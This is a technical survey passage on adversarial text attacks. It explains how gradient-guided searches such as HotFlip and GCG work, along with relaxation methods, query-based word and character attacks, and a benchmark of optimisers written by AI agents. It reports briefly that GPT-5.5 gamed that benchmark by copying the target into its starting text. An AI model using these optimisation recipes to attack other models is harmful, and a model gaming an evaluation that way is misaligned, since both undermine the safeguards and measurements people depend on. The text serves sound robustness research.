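Constraints on meaning and grammar reduce the number of candidates, but they can also leave two valid texts with only invalid texts between them. "He gave up smoking" and "He quit smoking" mean the same thing, but turning one into the other takes two word edits. After the first edit, the text is either "He gave smoking" or "He quit up smoking". A search that makes one edit at a time and rejects invalid texts at every step can't take either route. The search could treat "gave up" as a unit or check only the final text, but both options increase the number of candidates.

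A strict rule for replacing words leaves few options to search. Berger and colleagues found that with a cosine threshold of 0.9, about 73% of the words in the table of counter-fitted vectors have no permitted replacement. The rest have 2.63 on average, so the average over all words is 0.72. With this rule and further checks on similarity and grammar, greedy search succeeded on only 20.6% of the film reviews. Repeated random sampling reached 17.3%, and the best method they compared reached 22.0%, so the choice of search method made little difference.

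When the substitution rules allow only a few replacements, a search can test every version of the text. If five words in a sentence have three replacements each and the rest have none, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, including the original. The main risk is then that the rules exclude valid rewordings on which the model would fail.

### What a failed search shows

If a search finds a failure, anyone can confirm it by checking the text and running the model on it. If the search finds nothing, the result covers only the candidates it tried. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, give a bound for the second case. If a search finds no failures on n independently chosen inputs, then with confidence 1 − δ, the share of all such inputs on which it would succeed is at most

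1 − δ^(1/n)

For 300 reviews and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1%. But it applies only to that search. A different search might succeed on many of the same reviews, as particle swarm optimisation did on reviews where greedy search had failed.

A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness if every permitted change is close to a candidate that was tested. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that such a failure implies robustness within a slightly smaller budget. Their proof treats rewordings as continuous and their effects as linear, which is at best approximately true for small changes. The number of candidates required also grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the text can vary. With 20 directions, halving the distance between candidates requires about a million times as many candidates. For real text, the alternatives are to test every permitted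 candidate, which is feasible only when there are few, or to prove robustness mathematically.

Researchers can test whether a search is strong enough to find failures that exist. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) proposes first finding failures by brute force, then running the search on the same set of candidates. If the search finds nothing, it is too weak, because the set contains at least one failure.

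If a search succeeds on 40% of inputs for one model and 20% for another, the second model may be more robust, or its failures may be harder for that search to find. Running several different searches and counting an input as a failure if any search succeeds makes the second explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

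## Search guided by gradients

A search that runs the model on every candidate spends most of its time on useless replacements. With white-box access, the search can use the gradient to estimate at once roughly how much each possible replacement would change the loss, then test the most promising ones first. The search can't follow the gradient from one token to another because there is no text in between.

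### The linear estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, applied this idea to a classifier that reads text one character at a time. Suppose a token has the embedding e and a possible replacement has the embedding e′. The replacement moves the input by e′ − e, so the linear approximation gives

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the loss at every position. The search then uses dot products between these gradients and the entries of the embedding table to estimate how each replacement would change the loss, without running the model again. A text of 50 characters over a 27-character alphabet has 50 × 26 = 1,300 possible single-character replacements, so comparing them exactly would take 1,300 forward passes.

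Ebrahimi and colleagues write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the character in use and a 0 for every other character of the alphabet. Replacing "d" with "P" changes the entry for "d" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "P" from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the slope for "P" minus the slope for "d". Insertions and deletions shift the later characters of a word, so HotFlip treats each as a series of replacements. The vector for a series of N replacements has length √(2N). HotFlip divides the estimate by this length so that insertions and deletions in long words don't score highly just because they change many entries.

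To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search and recomputes the gradient after each edit. With a beam width of 10 and five edits, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. A beam search that computed every loss exactly would need about 10 × 5 × 50 × 27 = 67,500 forward passes for the 50-character text.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The search could change up to 10% of the characters, and on average it needed to change 4.18%. It succeeded on more than 90% of the stories, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's answer from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. People classified the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.71%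 compared with 87.49%.

The same method found far fewer failures when it replaced whole words in film reviews. Each replacement had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and be the same part of speech. The search also could not replace common words such as "the" or switch to another form of the same word. It found 41 examples with one or two replacements, or 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. Rules this strict leave few replacements to rank, so the low figure is weak evidence about the quality of the ranking.

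### When the jump is too long

The estimate is reliable only for embeddings close to e, and other tokens can be far away. An example in two dimensions shows how it can choose the wrong token. Put the embedding of "film" at (0, 0), and suppose that moving to a point (a, b) changes the loss by

2a + b − a²

The gradient at (0, 0) is (2, 1), so the estimate is 2a + b and leaves out the last term. The search is trying to raise the loss and has three possible replacements:

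| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" | (1, 1) | +3 | +2 |
| "picture" | (0.5, 1) | +2 | +1.75 |
| "flick" | (3, 0) | +6 | −3 |

The estimate is highest for "flick", which actually lowers the loss. The estimates for the two nearer tokens are too high by 1 and 0.25, but their order is correct.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, point out that a dot product combines direction with step size. In the example, "movie" is closer to the gradient's direction, with a cosine of 0.95 against 0.89 for "flick". "Flick" scores higher because it is about twice as far from the original token, and that distance also makes its estimate so poor. Ranking by cosine alone would choose "movie" here, but in other cases it could favour a token so close to the original that the swap hardly changes the loss.

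A small change to the input can also cause a large change inside the network. The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked computes a vector for each word from its characters. After a one-character replacement turned "local" into "loral", the nearest words to the new vector were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the closest five.

Hou and colleagues later ran HotFlip on three transformers that classify sentences from film reviews. It succeeded on 56.1% of the sentences for BERT, 23.3% for RoBERTa and 18.4% for ALBERT. A greedy search that ran the model to compare replacements succeeded on between 87.8% and 91.1%. The two searches took replacements from different sources, so HotFlip's linear estimate may explain only part of the gap.

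### From HotFlip to GCG

In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues used the estimate to look for universal triggers, short snippets that cause errors on any input they are attached to. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) traces their method of replacing tokens to HotFlip. The main difference from HotFlip is that the loss is summed over many inputs. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a single estimate can rank the replacements for all the inputs together. AutoPrompt (2020) uses a similar search to find prompts that draw out knowledge from a model.

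Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradient only to make a shortlist and lets exact losses decide. Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit.", the target answer is "banana", and the search may add 20 tokens after the prompt. The loss is the negative log-probability of "banana", so the search now tries to lower it. The steps are:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at each of the 20 added positions.
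2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates, for example the top 100.
3. Draw a random batch from the resulting 2,000 single-token replacements, for example 256 of them, and compute the exact loss of each.
4. Keep the version with the lowest loss and go back to step 1.

An exact check would have exposed "flick" in the example above. The estimate therefore only has to be good enough to get some helpful replacements into the batch, even if it doesn't rank the best one first.

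With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to replace one of the 20 added tokens, so testing 256 of them reduces the computation in a step by a factor of nearly 8,000. A run of 500 steps still tests 128,000 candidates and needs another 500 forward and 500 backward passes for the gradients. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) write in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that searches of this kind usually need more than 100,000 model calls. They ran GCG with the largest batches their memory allowed, which were 256 candidates on one model and 160 on others.

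GCG replaces one token per step, so like other greedy searches, it can miss pairs of changes that work only together. The gradient also depends on the tokens currently in place. ARCA, another search from 2023, averages the gradient over random substitutions at a position so that the estimate depends less on the current token there.

### Predicting the gradient

GCG uses the gradient only to propose candidates, so an approximation that takes less compute may be good enough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replace the backward pass with a linear map. They use linear regression to predict the gradient's direction from the vectors that the model computes for each token at one intermediate layer. The forward pass can stop at that layer, which saves more time.

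Fitting the map requires examples of vectors and true gradients, collected from texts that resemble the ones GCG passes through as it runs. The fitted map works only for a particular model, layer, loss and kind of prompt, so changing any of these requires another fit. In one experiment, which moved embeddings directly instead of replacing tokens, the fit took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the method had to process at least 1,280 inputs before it saved time overall.

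In GCG, predicted gradients made the search 1.5 to 3 times as fast and left the success rate about the same. They usually lowered the success rate in attacks that move the embeddings directly and never check an exact loss. Taking more steps in these attacks also helped less than it did with true gradients, probably because prediction errors build up.

The speedup from removing the gradient computation depends on how many candidates each step tests. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a step tests 256 candidates, the gradient then accounts for only about 1% of the computation. A speedup of 1.5 to 3 times is plausible only if the steps test few candidates or the backward pass is slow for another reason, such as its memory use.

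### Searching for a distribution of texts

Relaxation methods make fuller use of the gradient. They feed the model mixtures of tokens, use the gradient to adjust the mixtures, and convert the result to text. GBDA, by Guo and colleagues, keeps a score for every vocabulary token at each position in the text. A softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities, and the search adjusts the scores until texts sampled from these probabilities tend to mislead the model.

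No gradient can pass through a random draw of a token. Guo and colleagues therefore approximate the draw with the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise g to each score, divides by a temperature T, and applies the softmax:

p_j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v)/T)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so the token with the highest total θ + g is a random draw from the original probabilities. Suppose "film" has a score of 1 and "movie" has a score of 0, which gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the noise is 0.2 for "film" and 1.7 for "movie", the totals are 1.2 and 1.7, so "movie" is drawn. With T = 1, the model receives a mixture of 62% "movie" and 38% "film". With T = 0.1, the mixture is more than 99% "movie". A low temperature therefore keeps the mixtures close to real text but makes the gradient less smooth.

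The full loss has three parts:

margin loss + λ₁ · (improbability of the text) + λ₂ · (1 − R)

A language model with the same tokenizer computes the second part, and R is the BERTScore similarity to the original. Both can be computed for mixtures as well as for real tokens, so the gradient can include all three parts. Guo and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and chose λ₂ between 20 and 200. At each position, they start the original token with a score of 12 or 15 and every other token with a score of 0, which gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99% when the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. The search takes 100 steps, with ten random mixtures per step.

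GBDA draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one that the model gets wrong. Some draws fail because the search optimised mixtures of tokens, while the model now receives whole tokens. GBDA also draws each token independently of the others. If one position is split evenly between "New" and "Los", and the next between "York" and "Angeles", about half of the draws will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The fluency penalty makes such splits less likely but doesn't rule them out.

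Drawing texts from optimised probabilities helps when attacking a different model. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, then tested the drawn texts on BERT, using only BERT's answers. This lowered BERT's accuracy at classifying news topics to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries.

GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them, because the number of positions is fixed. It is also wasteful, because it needs a score for every vocabulary token at every position, even though the final text usually differs from the original in only a few places. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a text of 50 tokens needs 1.5 million scores.

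GBDA was a clear advance when it appeared. It lowered BERT's accuracy to 2.5% on AG News, a set of news stories. BERT-Attack, which replaces words with BERT's own guesses and has no access to gradients, lowered it only to 10.6%. But when Hou and colleagues ran GBDA on the same kind of stories and allowed changes to at most a quarter of the words, it succeeded on only 70.3% of the stories. Guo and colleagues had set no such limit and relied on penalties alone, which may explain much of the difference.

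The penalties also fail to prevent some changes of meaning. In one published example, GBDA changed "no" to "varying" in a sentence about there being "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration of pesticide in water, and the model's prediction switched from contradiction to entailment. Removing the negation changes the sentence's meaning, so the new prediction is not clearly a mistake. In a story about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union, the search replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona" in one place, which left the sentence fluent but made it false.

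### Choosing the position and the replacement together

Hou and colleagues' TextGrad first uses a language model to produce a short list of replacements for each position. It then keeps a probability of changing each position and a probability of choosing each replacement there. With 50 replacements per position, a text of 50 tokens needs about 2,550 numbers instead of GBDA's 1.5 million.

At each step, TextGrad draws 20 real texts from these probabilities and averages their gradients. It uses the average to update the probabilities, then brings them back within their limits. One limit is that the probabilities of change must add up to no more than the budget k.

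Optimising both sets together can help when edits interact. In the made-up review "A warm and funny film" from the previous section, replacing "funny" has a large effect only once "warm" has changed. The gradient can reflect this effect in draws that change "warm", so the search can raise both probabilities.

TextGrad computes its losses on real texts, so converting the result to text is less of a problem than with GBDA. Its weak point is the gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change to a text's embeddings. TextGrad uses it to adjust the probability of a complete replacement, which brings back the error of the linear estimate. The average over 20 draws is also noisy. The budget limits only the sum of the probabilities, so a draw can contain more than k changes and still needs checking.

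Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with a greedy search that used the same list of replacements, so the difference in their success rates comes mainly from the search method. Against BERT, TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of the film review sentences and greedy search on 87.8%. On news topics, the rates were 74.5% and 60.4%. TextGrad averaged 3.65 seconds per film review sentence and GBDA 11.44, while TextFooler, which needs no gradients, took about one second.

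### Projected gradient descent on token mixtures

A standard attack on images takes a step along the gradient and then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. Geisler and colleagues adapt this to text by adjusting the mixture weights at each position. The permitted weights are those that are never negative and add up to 1, a set called the probability simplex.

Suppose a position has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three tokens, and a gradient step changes them to 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. These weights aren't permitted because they add up to 1.2 and one is negative. Projection finds the nearest permitted weights by subtracting the same amount from each and setting any negative result to zero. Subtracting 0.15 here gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which removes the third token. In one example that Geisler and colleagues plot, this kind of projection cut the number of tokens with nonzero weight from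 about 65,000 to about 10 per position.

A second projection pushes the weights closer to a single token. It limits their Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights and is zero when one token has all the weight. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 have an index of 0.375. If the limit is 0.18, the projection moves them away from an even split, to 0.9 and 0.1. The search tightens the limit gradually because settling on one token too early would keep it from trying others.

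After each step, the method picks the token with the largest weight at every position, computes the exact loss of the resulting text, and saves the best text found so far. This takes one extra forward pass per step, where GCG may need hundreds. Because keeping only the top token discards the smaller weights, a good mixture is not guaranteed to give a good text. Geisler and colleagues report that many steps can pass before the best text improves, and that finding good real tokens seems much harder than finding good mixtures.

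This method can also change the number of tokens, which GBDA can't. It gives each position a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the other positions can attend to it. At 0 the token has no effect, so the search can gradually add or remove tokens by changing this number.

There are arguments for and against using ordinary distance in the projection. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), which is about how models choose output tokens, argues that ordinary distance suits probabilities badly, especially when most tokens should have a weight near zero. An alternative is to multiply each weight by an exponential of its gradient step and then rescale the weights. In the example above, the weights would become 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, so the third token's weight would shrink but stay above zero. Geisler and colleagues consider the exact zeros from the ordinary projection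 an advantage, because the aim is to end with one token.

*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) uses the multiplying version for ordinary writing tasks, with a straight-through estimator. The model receives the most likely token at each position, but the gradient adjusts the whole mixture as if the mixture had been the input. The loss is therefore always computed on real text, although the gradient doesn't exactly match the loss function.

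Other searches change the embeddings directly instead of using mixture weights. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shifts each embedding along the gradient and then replaces it with the nearest one from an allowed set, which can contain typos, WordNet synonyms or words that BERT represents similarly in the same context. It does this at every step, so the search stays close to real text. But if the nearest allowed token is the original one, the step doesn't change the text. On restaurant and business reviews with five possible ratings, the method lowered BERT's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% by changing fewer than 5% of the words.

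### A test with a known answer

Researchers usually can't tell how close a search came to the best text, because they don't know what the best text is. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, avoid this problem with a different task. They give a model a hidden prompt, record its output probabilities, and test whether a search can recover the exact prompt from those probabilities. Any other text should give different probabilities, so there is one right answer.

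SODA is a relaxation that applies a softmax to adjustable scores. It pulls the scores back towards zero after every step and restarts from random values if it gets stuck. After each step, it also checks whether the highest-scoring tokens already give the right output. In a comparison that included GCG and ARCA, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of prompts made of one to ten random tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method.

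Recovery fell steeply as prompts got longer, which the average doesn't show. On a model with 33 million weights, SODA recovered 98.5% of five-token prompts but only 13.6% of ten-token prompts. On Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about 90 times as large, it recovered 42.4% of five-token prompts and no ten-token prompts. In the failed cases, the search missed a solution that existed, even with the full output probabilities to guide it. An adversarial search has an easier task, since many different texts may cause the failure it is looking for.

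### Comparing optimisers under one budget

*Claudini* (2026) provides the most extensive recent comparison, testing 33 earlier methods against optimisers written by AI agents. In its basic test, a search chooses 15 tokens to make a model write a given sequence of ten random tokens. There is no other prompt and no original text to stay close to, so the test measures only how well a search can lower a loss. Random targets prevent a method from benefiting from phrases the model is already likely to write.

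Each method can use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per target. For a model with 7 billion weights, this allows roughly 290,000 forward passes over the 25 tokens involved. Any backward passes count toward the same limit.

The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, worked in a loop of reading the existing code and results, writing a new optimiser, testing it on five targets and using the outcome to plan the next one. Over 100 experiments, the work moved from Qwen 2.5 7B to Llama 2 7B and then to Gemma 7B. For comparison, *Claudini* also tuned the settings of 25 earlier methods automatically, with 100 trials each on Qwen. The table gives losses on targets that neither the agents nor the tuning had used. The last column averages over five models, two of which were not used in development.

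| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal triggers (2019) | 12.01 | 8.12 | 8.23 |
| GBDA (2021) | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| GCG (2023) | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Projected gradient descent (2024) | 7.12 | 3.54 | 4.44 |
| I-GCG-LSGM (2024), best without tuning | 4.05 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned, best earlier method | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
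| claude_v82, written by an agent | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

These losses appear from their size to be averages per target token, since guessing evenly among Qwen's roughly 152,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.9. If so, a loss of 7.62 means a typical probability of about 0.05% for each target token, a loss of 2.24 means about 11%, and a loss of 0.27 means about 76%.

GBDA's poor result is partly due to the task. Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to alter an existing text until a classifier fails, but here it starts with no text and has to make the model output ten exact tokens. *Claudini* also removed some parts of other methods that were specific to their original purpose, so a high loss doesn't show that a method is weak at its original task.

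Tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost as low as that of I-GCG-LSGM, the best of its untuned variants. A new method that outperforms GCG run with standard settings may therefore do so because of better settings.

The agent's optimiser has the lowest average loss, but on Llama 2 it does worse than tuned GCG and slightly worse than untuned GCG, although the agent had used Llama 2 during development. On Gemma 2 2B, one of the two new models, an earlier relaxation called ADC reached a loss of 0.27, compared with 1.41 for claude_v82. The comparison with the tuned methods is also somewhat uneven, because the tuning used one model and the agents used three.

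Most of the gains came from recombining known parts. The agent built claude_v82 on ADC, which starts with broad mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows them to single ones. The agent added I-GCG-LSGM's way of rescaling the gradient inside the network, changed how the loss combines several parallel attempts, and then tried dozens of settings. Although GCG and its descendants dominate the field, the best optimiser is a relaxation, which suggests that the weak results of early relaxations came more from their details than from the approach.

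Both models reached much lower losses when they started with more of the earlier methods. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss on the development targets was 0.12 when it started with all 33 methods and their results, and 2.12 when it started with only GCG, even though it could search the internet and found another published method there. For GPT-5.5, the best losses were 1.06 and 6.03.

GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut. The search could choose 15 tokens and the target had only ten, so GPT-5.5 put the target in the starting text. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any real optimiser achieved. The rules allowed this, but the method only makes the attacked model repeat what it has just read, so *Claudini* left it out of the main comparison.

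Most ideas came from earlier methods, and the few new ones were mostly ways to escape when a search gets stuck. One version counted the steps since an attempt had last improved and replaced some of its tokens at random when the count grew too high. Its best loss on the development targets was 0.37, so it did not beat claude_v82. *Claudini* attributes the lack of new ideas partly to the set-up, in which an agent could learn only from complete runs and could not easily examine partway through why a search was failing.

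## Search by queries, one word or character at a time

A search without gradients can get information about a model only by sending it texts and comparing the outputs. Each run of the model on a text is a query. Commercial services charge for queries and may limit them, so a search should use them on the words or characters that matter most.

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, divide attacks into four parts: a goal, a set of possible changes, constraints on the result, and a search method. Many published attacks differ from each other in only one of these parts. Most of them search in roughly the same way:

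1. Mask or delete each word in turn and record how much the loss rises.
2. Start with the word that had the largest effect and propose replacements for it.
3. Discard the replacements that break the constraints.
4. Run the model on the remaining versions and keep the most damaging one.
5. Stop if the model is wrong. Otherwise, go on to the next word.

### The scheme on one sentence

Suppose a model correctly classifies the review "The tour was short but delightful" as positive. The table gives invented values for the margin loss, which is above zero when the model is wrong.

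| Masked word | Margin loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | |
| "delightful" | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| "tour" | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| "The", "was" or "but" | −2.0 | 0 |
| "short" | −2.3 | −0.3 |

The search starts with "delightful" and finds four candidates. Two break the constraints, because "dreadful" reverses the meaning and "delicious" doesn't suit a tour. The loss is −0.9 with "enjoyable" and −1.2 with "charming", so the search keeps "enjoyable". For "tour", it tries "trip" and "visit", which give losses of −0.7 and +0.1. The model now labels "The visit was short but enjoyable" as negative, so the search stops after 11 queries: one for the original, six for the ranking and four for the replacements.

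Masking a word shows how much the model relied on it, but not how much replacing it with another word would raise the loss. Masking "tour" raised the loss by 0.1, while changing it to "visit" raised it by 1.0. A ranking based on masking can therefore put a useful position far down the list.

### Replacements from word vectors

TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), follows this scheme. It ranks words by how far the score of the right label falls when each one is deleted. If the deletion changes the model's answer, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score. It then drops common words such as "the" from the ranking.

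For each remaining word, TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours from a table of counter-fitted vectors. The paper sets the minimum cosine similarity at 0.7, although the version that Morris and colleagues worked from used 0.5 before they tightened it. A candidate must also be the same part of speech as the original word and keep the sentence similar enough, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. If several candidates mislead the model, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

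TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words and used an average of 166 queries. On full-length film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words changed, but TextFooler used an average of 1,134 queries. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, at about five to eight queries per word across five datasets with average lengths from 20 to 885 words.

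A word vector doesn't depend on the sentence around the word, so choosing substitutes by word vector often gives strange results. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

### Replacements from a masked language model

A masked language model, such as the original BERT, learns to fill in blanks from the words on both sides, so it can propose words that suit the sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to propose replacements and attacks another copy trained as a classifier.

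BERT-Attack ranks the words by masking each in turn, but it leaves the text unmasked when it uses BERT to generate replacements. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits the blank just as well. If "cat" is left in, BERT's other suggestions tend to be closer to it in meaning. A single run of BERT on the unmasked text also gives candidates for every position.

BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so Li and colleagues remove antonyms with a dictionary, but only for sentiment tasks. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the attack on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it changed "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" to "Everyone really hates the newest benefits".

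Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces take extra computation. Fifty suggestions for each of three pieces make 125,000 combinations, which the attacker's copy of BERT has to rank by perplexity. None of this counts as a query, because it doesn't involve the attacked model.

BAE, the method of Garg and Ramakrishnan, masks the word to be replaced and takes BERT's 50 best guesses for the blank. It removes guesses that change the part of speech or bring the sentence's similarity to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, below 0.8. The similarity check is needed because BERT may suggest "bad" for the blank in "the food was good", but sentence encoders are poor at detecting such changes. Studies disagree about how well BAE's texts keep their sentiment. On three datasets, Garg and Ramakrishnan's judges recognised the original sentiment in 84% to 85% of the texts in which BAE had replaced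 words, compared with 79% to 83% of TextFooler's. In a later study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers agreed with the original label only about 55% of the time on texts altered by BAE and CLARE.

BAE can also place a blank beside a word and fill it with a word BERT predicts. Most of its strength against BERT comes from this option. With replacement alone, BAE was weaker than TextFooler on six of seven datasets. On Amazon reviews, for example, it lowered BERT's accuracy from 96% to 36%, while TextFooler lowered it to 30%. When BAE could either replace a word or insert one at each position, accuracy fell to 11%.

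Insertions also raised the similarity scores, because every original word stays in the text. But Garg and Ramakrishnan found that people judged text with both replacements and insertions less natural than text with replacements alone, even though the encoder gave it higher scores. They take this as evidence against relying on the encoder.

### Recombining whole texts

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE change one word at a time and never undo a change. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts. It makes a new text from two parents by copying the word at each position from one of them at random. It then mutates the new text by replacing a word with another whose counter-fitted vector is close to the original word's. Texts that bring the model closer to an error are more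 likely to become parents.

This can help when edits work only in combination. In the earlier example, greedy search failed on "A warm and funny film" because the only successful pair of changes did not include the best single change. Suppose a population contains "A tender and funny film" and "A warm and droll film". A child that takes "tender" from the first parent and "droll" from the second is the text that greedy search missed.

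A genetic algorithm can also be useful when the model returns only its answer. Masking one word then usually reveals nothing, because the answer stays the same. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, a 2020 paper, describes a method that first picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms until the model makes an error. The resulting text is adversarial but differs from the original more than necessary.

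The search next restores each original word separately and records which restorations leave the model wrong. It ranks these by how similar they make the text to the original, then restores the words in that order as long as the model stays wrong. The genetic algorithm starts from the resulting text.

### What each search costs

Li and colleagues compared three of these methods on BERT. Each cell gives the accuracy after the attack and the average number of queries.

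| Texts and average length | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news stories, 43 words | 10.6%, 213 | 12.5%, 357 | 51%, 3,495 |
| Business reviews, 157 words | 5.1%, 273 | 6.6%, 743 | 31.0%, 6,137 |
| Film reviews, 215 words | 11.4%, 454 | 13.6%, 1,134 | 45.7%, 6,493 |
| News articles, 885 words | 15.5%, 1,558 | 19.3%, 4,403 | 58.3%, 28,508 |

Ranking takes about one query per word, so an average film review needs about 215 queries before the search tries any replacement. BERT-Attack then uses about 240 more to test candidates, and TextFooler about 920. BERT-Attack therefore seems to find a damaging word sooner, but it also has fewer rules, since it doesn't require a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. The figures for the genetic algorithm are less certain, because those for film reviews and news articles come from only 50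 texts each.

The three methods choose from different sets of words, so the comparison doesn't show that a genetic algorithm is a worse search. Berger and colleagues remove this difference by giving every search the same 50 nearest words at each position. The table shows some of their results for BERT on one-sentence film reviews, where the searches had no other rules on meaning or grammar.

| Search | Success | Queries | Words changed |
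|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, all positions compared at each step | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam of width eight | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 99.6% | 2,579 | 10.3% |
| One pass, words ranked by deletion | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| One pass, words in random order | 99.6% | 173 | 20.2% |
| Estimated gradient | 97.9% | 119 | 17.8% |
| Repeated random replacements | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Farthest of the 50 words, one pass | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |

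DiscreteZOO, Berger and colleagues' own method, estimates the gradient by swapping in a sample of neighbouring words and measuring how much each changes the loss. It combines these changes into a direction in a separate table of embeddings, moves the word's embedding in that direction, and picks the nearest word. Berger and colleagues expected this to beat simpler searches, as a similar method does on images. It gave little improvement, and they conclude that simple heuristics suffice on these tests.

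The success rates support that conclusion, but the last column weakens it, because repeated random replacement changed four times as many words as greedy search did. If the rules allowed changes to only a tenth of the words, random replacement would probably fail far more often. Compared with a random order, ranking the words by deletion reduced the number of queries by only about 15% and the number of changes by about a fifth.

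More broadly, Berger and colleagues argue that the standard tests don't show which searches are better, because almost any search succeeds with no rules and the strict rules leave hardly any words to choose from. Between these extremes, the choice of search can matter, as it did in Yoo and colleagues' tests with WordNet synonyms.

Query counts also depend on what researchers include. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports the average number of queries per adversarial example, but excludes those used beforehand to train its attacker on cheaper models. This is reasonable if someone will attack many texts, because the training queries are spread across them, but it understates the number needed to attack a single text.

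### Charmer's search over characters

Character edits don't need a source of synonyms, since the alphabet supplies all the candidates. The difficulty is that a sentence has many more characters than words, and an edit may also insert or delete one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, Charmer, first turns all three kinds of edit into replacements, using the gap markers described in the section on edit distance. With the markers added, "film" becomes the expanded string

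_f_i_l_m_

Replacing the "l" in "film" with "r" gives "firm" once the markers are removed. Replacing the last marker with "s" gives "films", and replacing "l" with a marker gives "fim".

Charmer then searches in a loop:

1. At each place in turn, put in a test character, remove the markers and compute the margin loss. The test character is a space. If the place already holds a space, use a gap marker instead, which deletes it.
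2. Keep the 20 places where the test raised the loss most.
3. At each of these places, try every character of the alphabet and the gap marker. Keep the text with the highest loss.
4. Stop if the model is wrong. Otherwise, expand the new text and start again, up to a limit of ten edits, or 20 for news stories.

Testing positions first avoids most of the queries. The film review sentences have 214 positions on average and an alphabet of 55 characters, so trying every character at every position would take about 12,000 queries per edit. Testing the positions takes 214 queries and trying replacements at 20 of them takes 20 × 56 = 1,120, for a total of 1,334. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 positions because the success rate rose little beyond that number. At every number they tried, positions chosen with the test character gave a much higher success rate than positions chosen at random.

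A faster version keeps only the best place, which reduces the number of queries to about 270 per edit. Both versions test the places again after each edit. Earlier character attacks such as DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words once and then add typos to the top ones, so they can't account for how one edit changes the effect of the next.

The next table compares the methods on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. "Edits" is the average edit distance in characters. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used only the fast version, because larger models take longer to run.

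| Method | Success on BERT | Edits | Seconds | Success on Llama 2 | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.90 | 85.79% | 20.91 |
| BERT-Attack | 69.57% | 12.19 | 239.80 | 57.86% | 12.05 |
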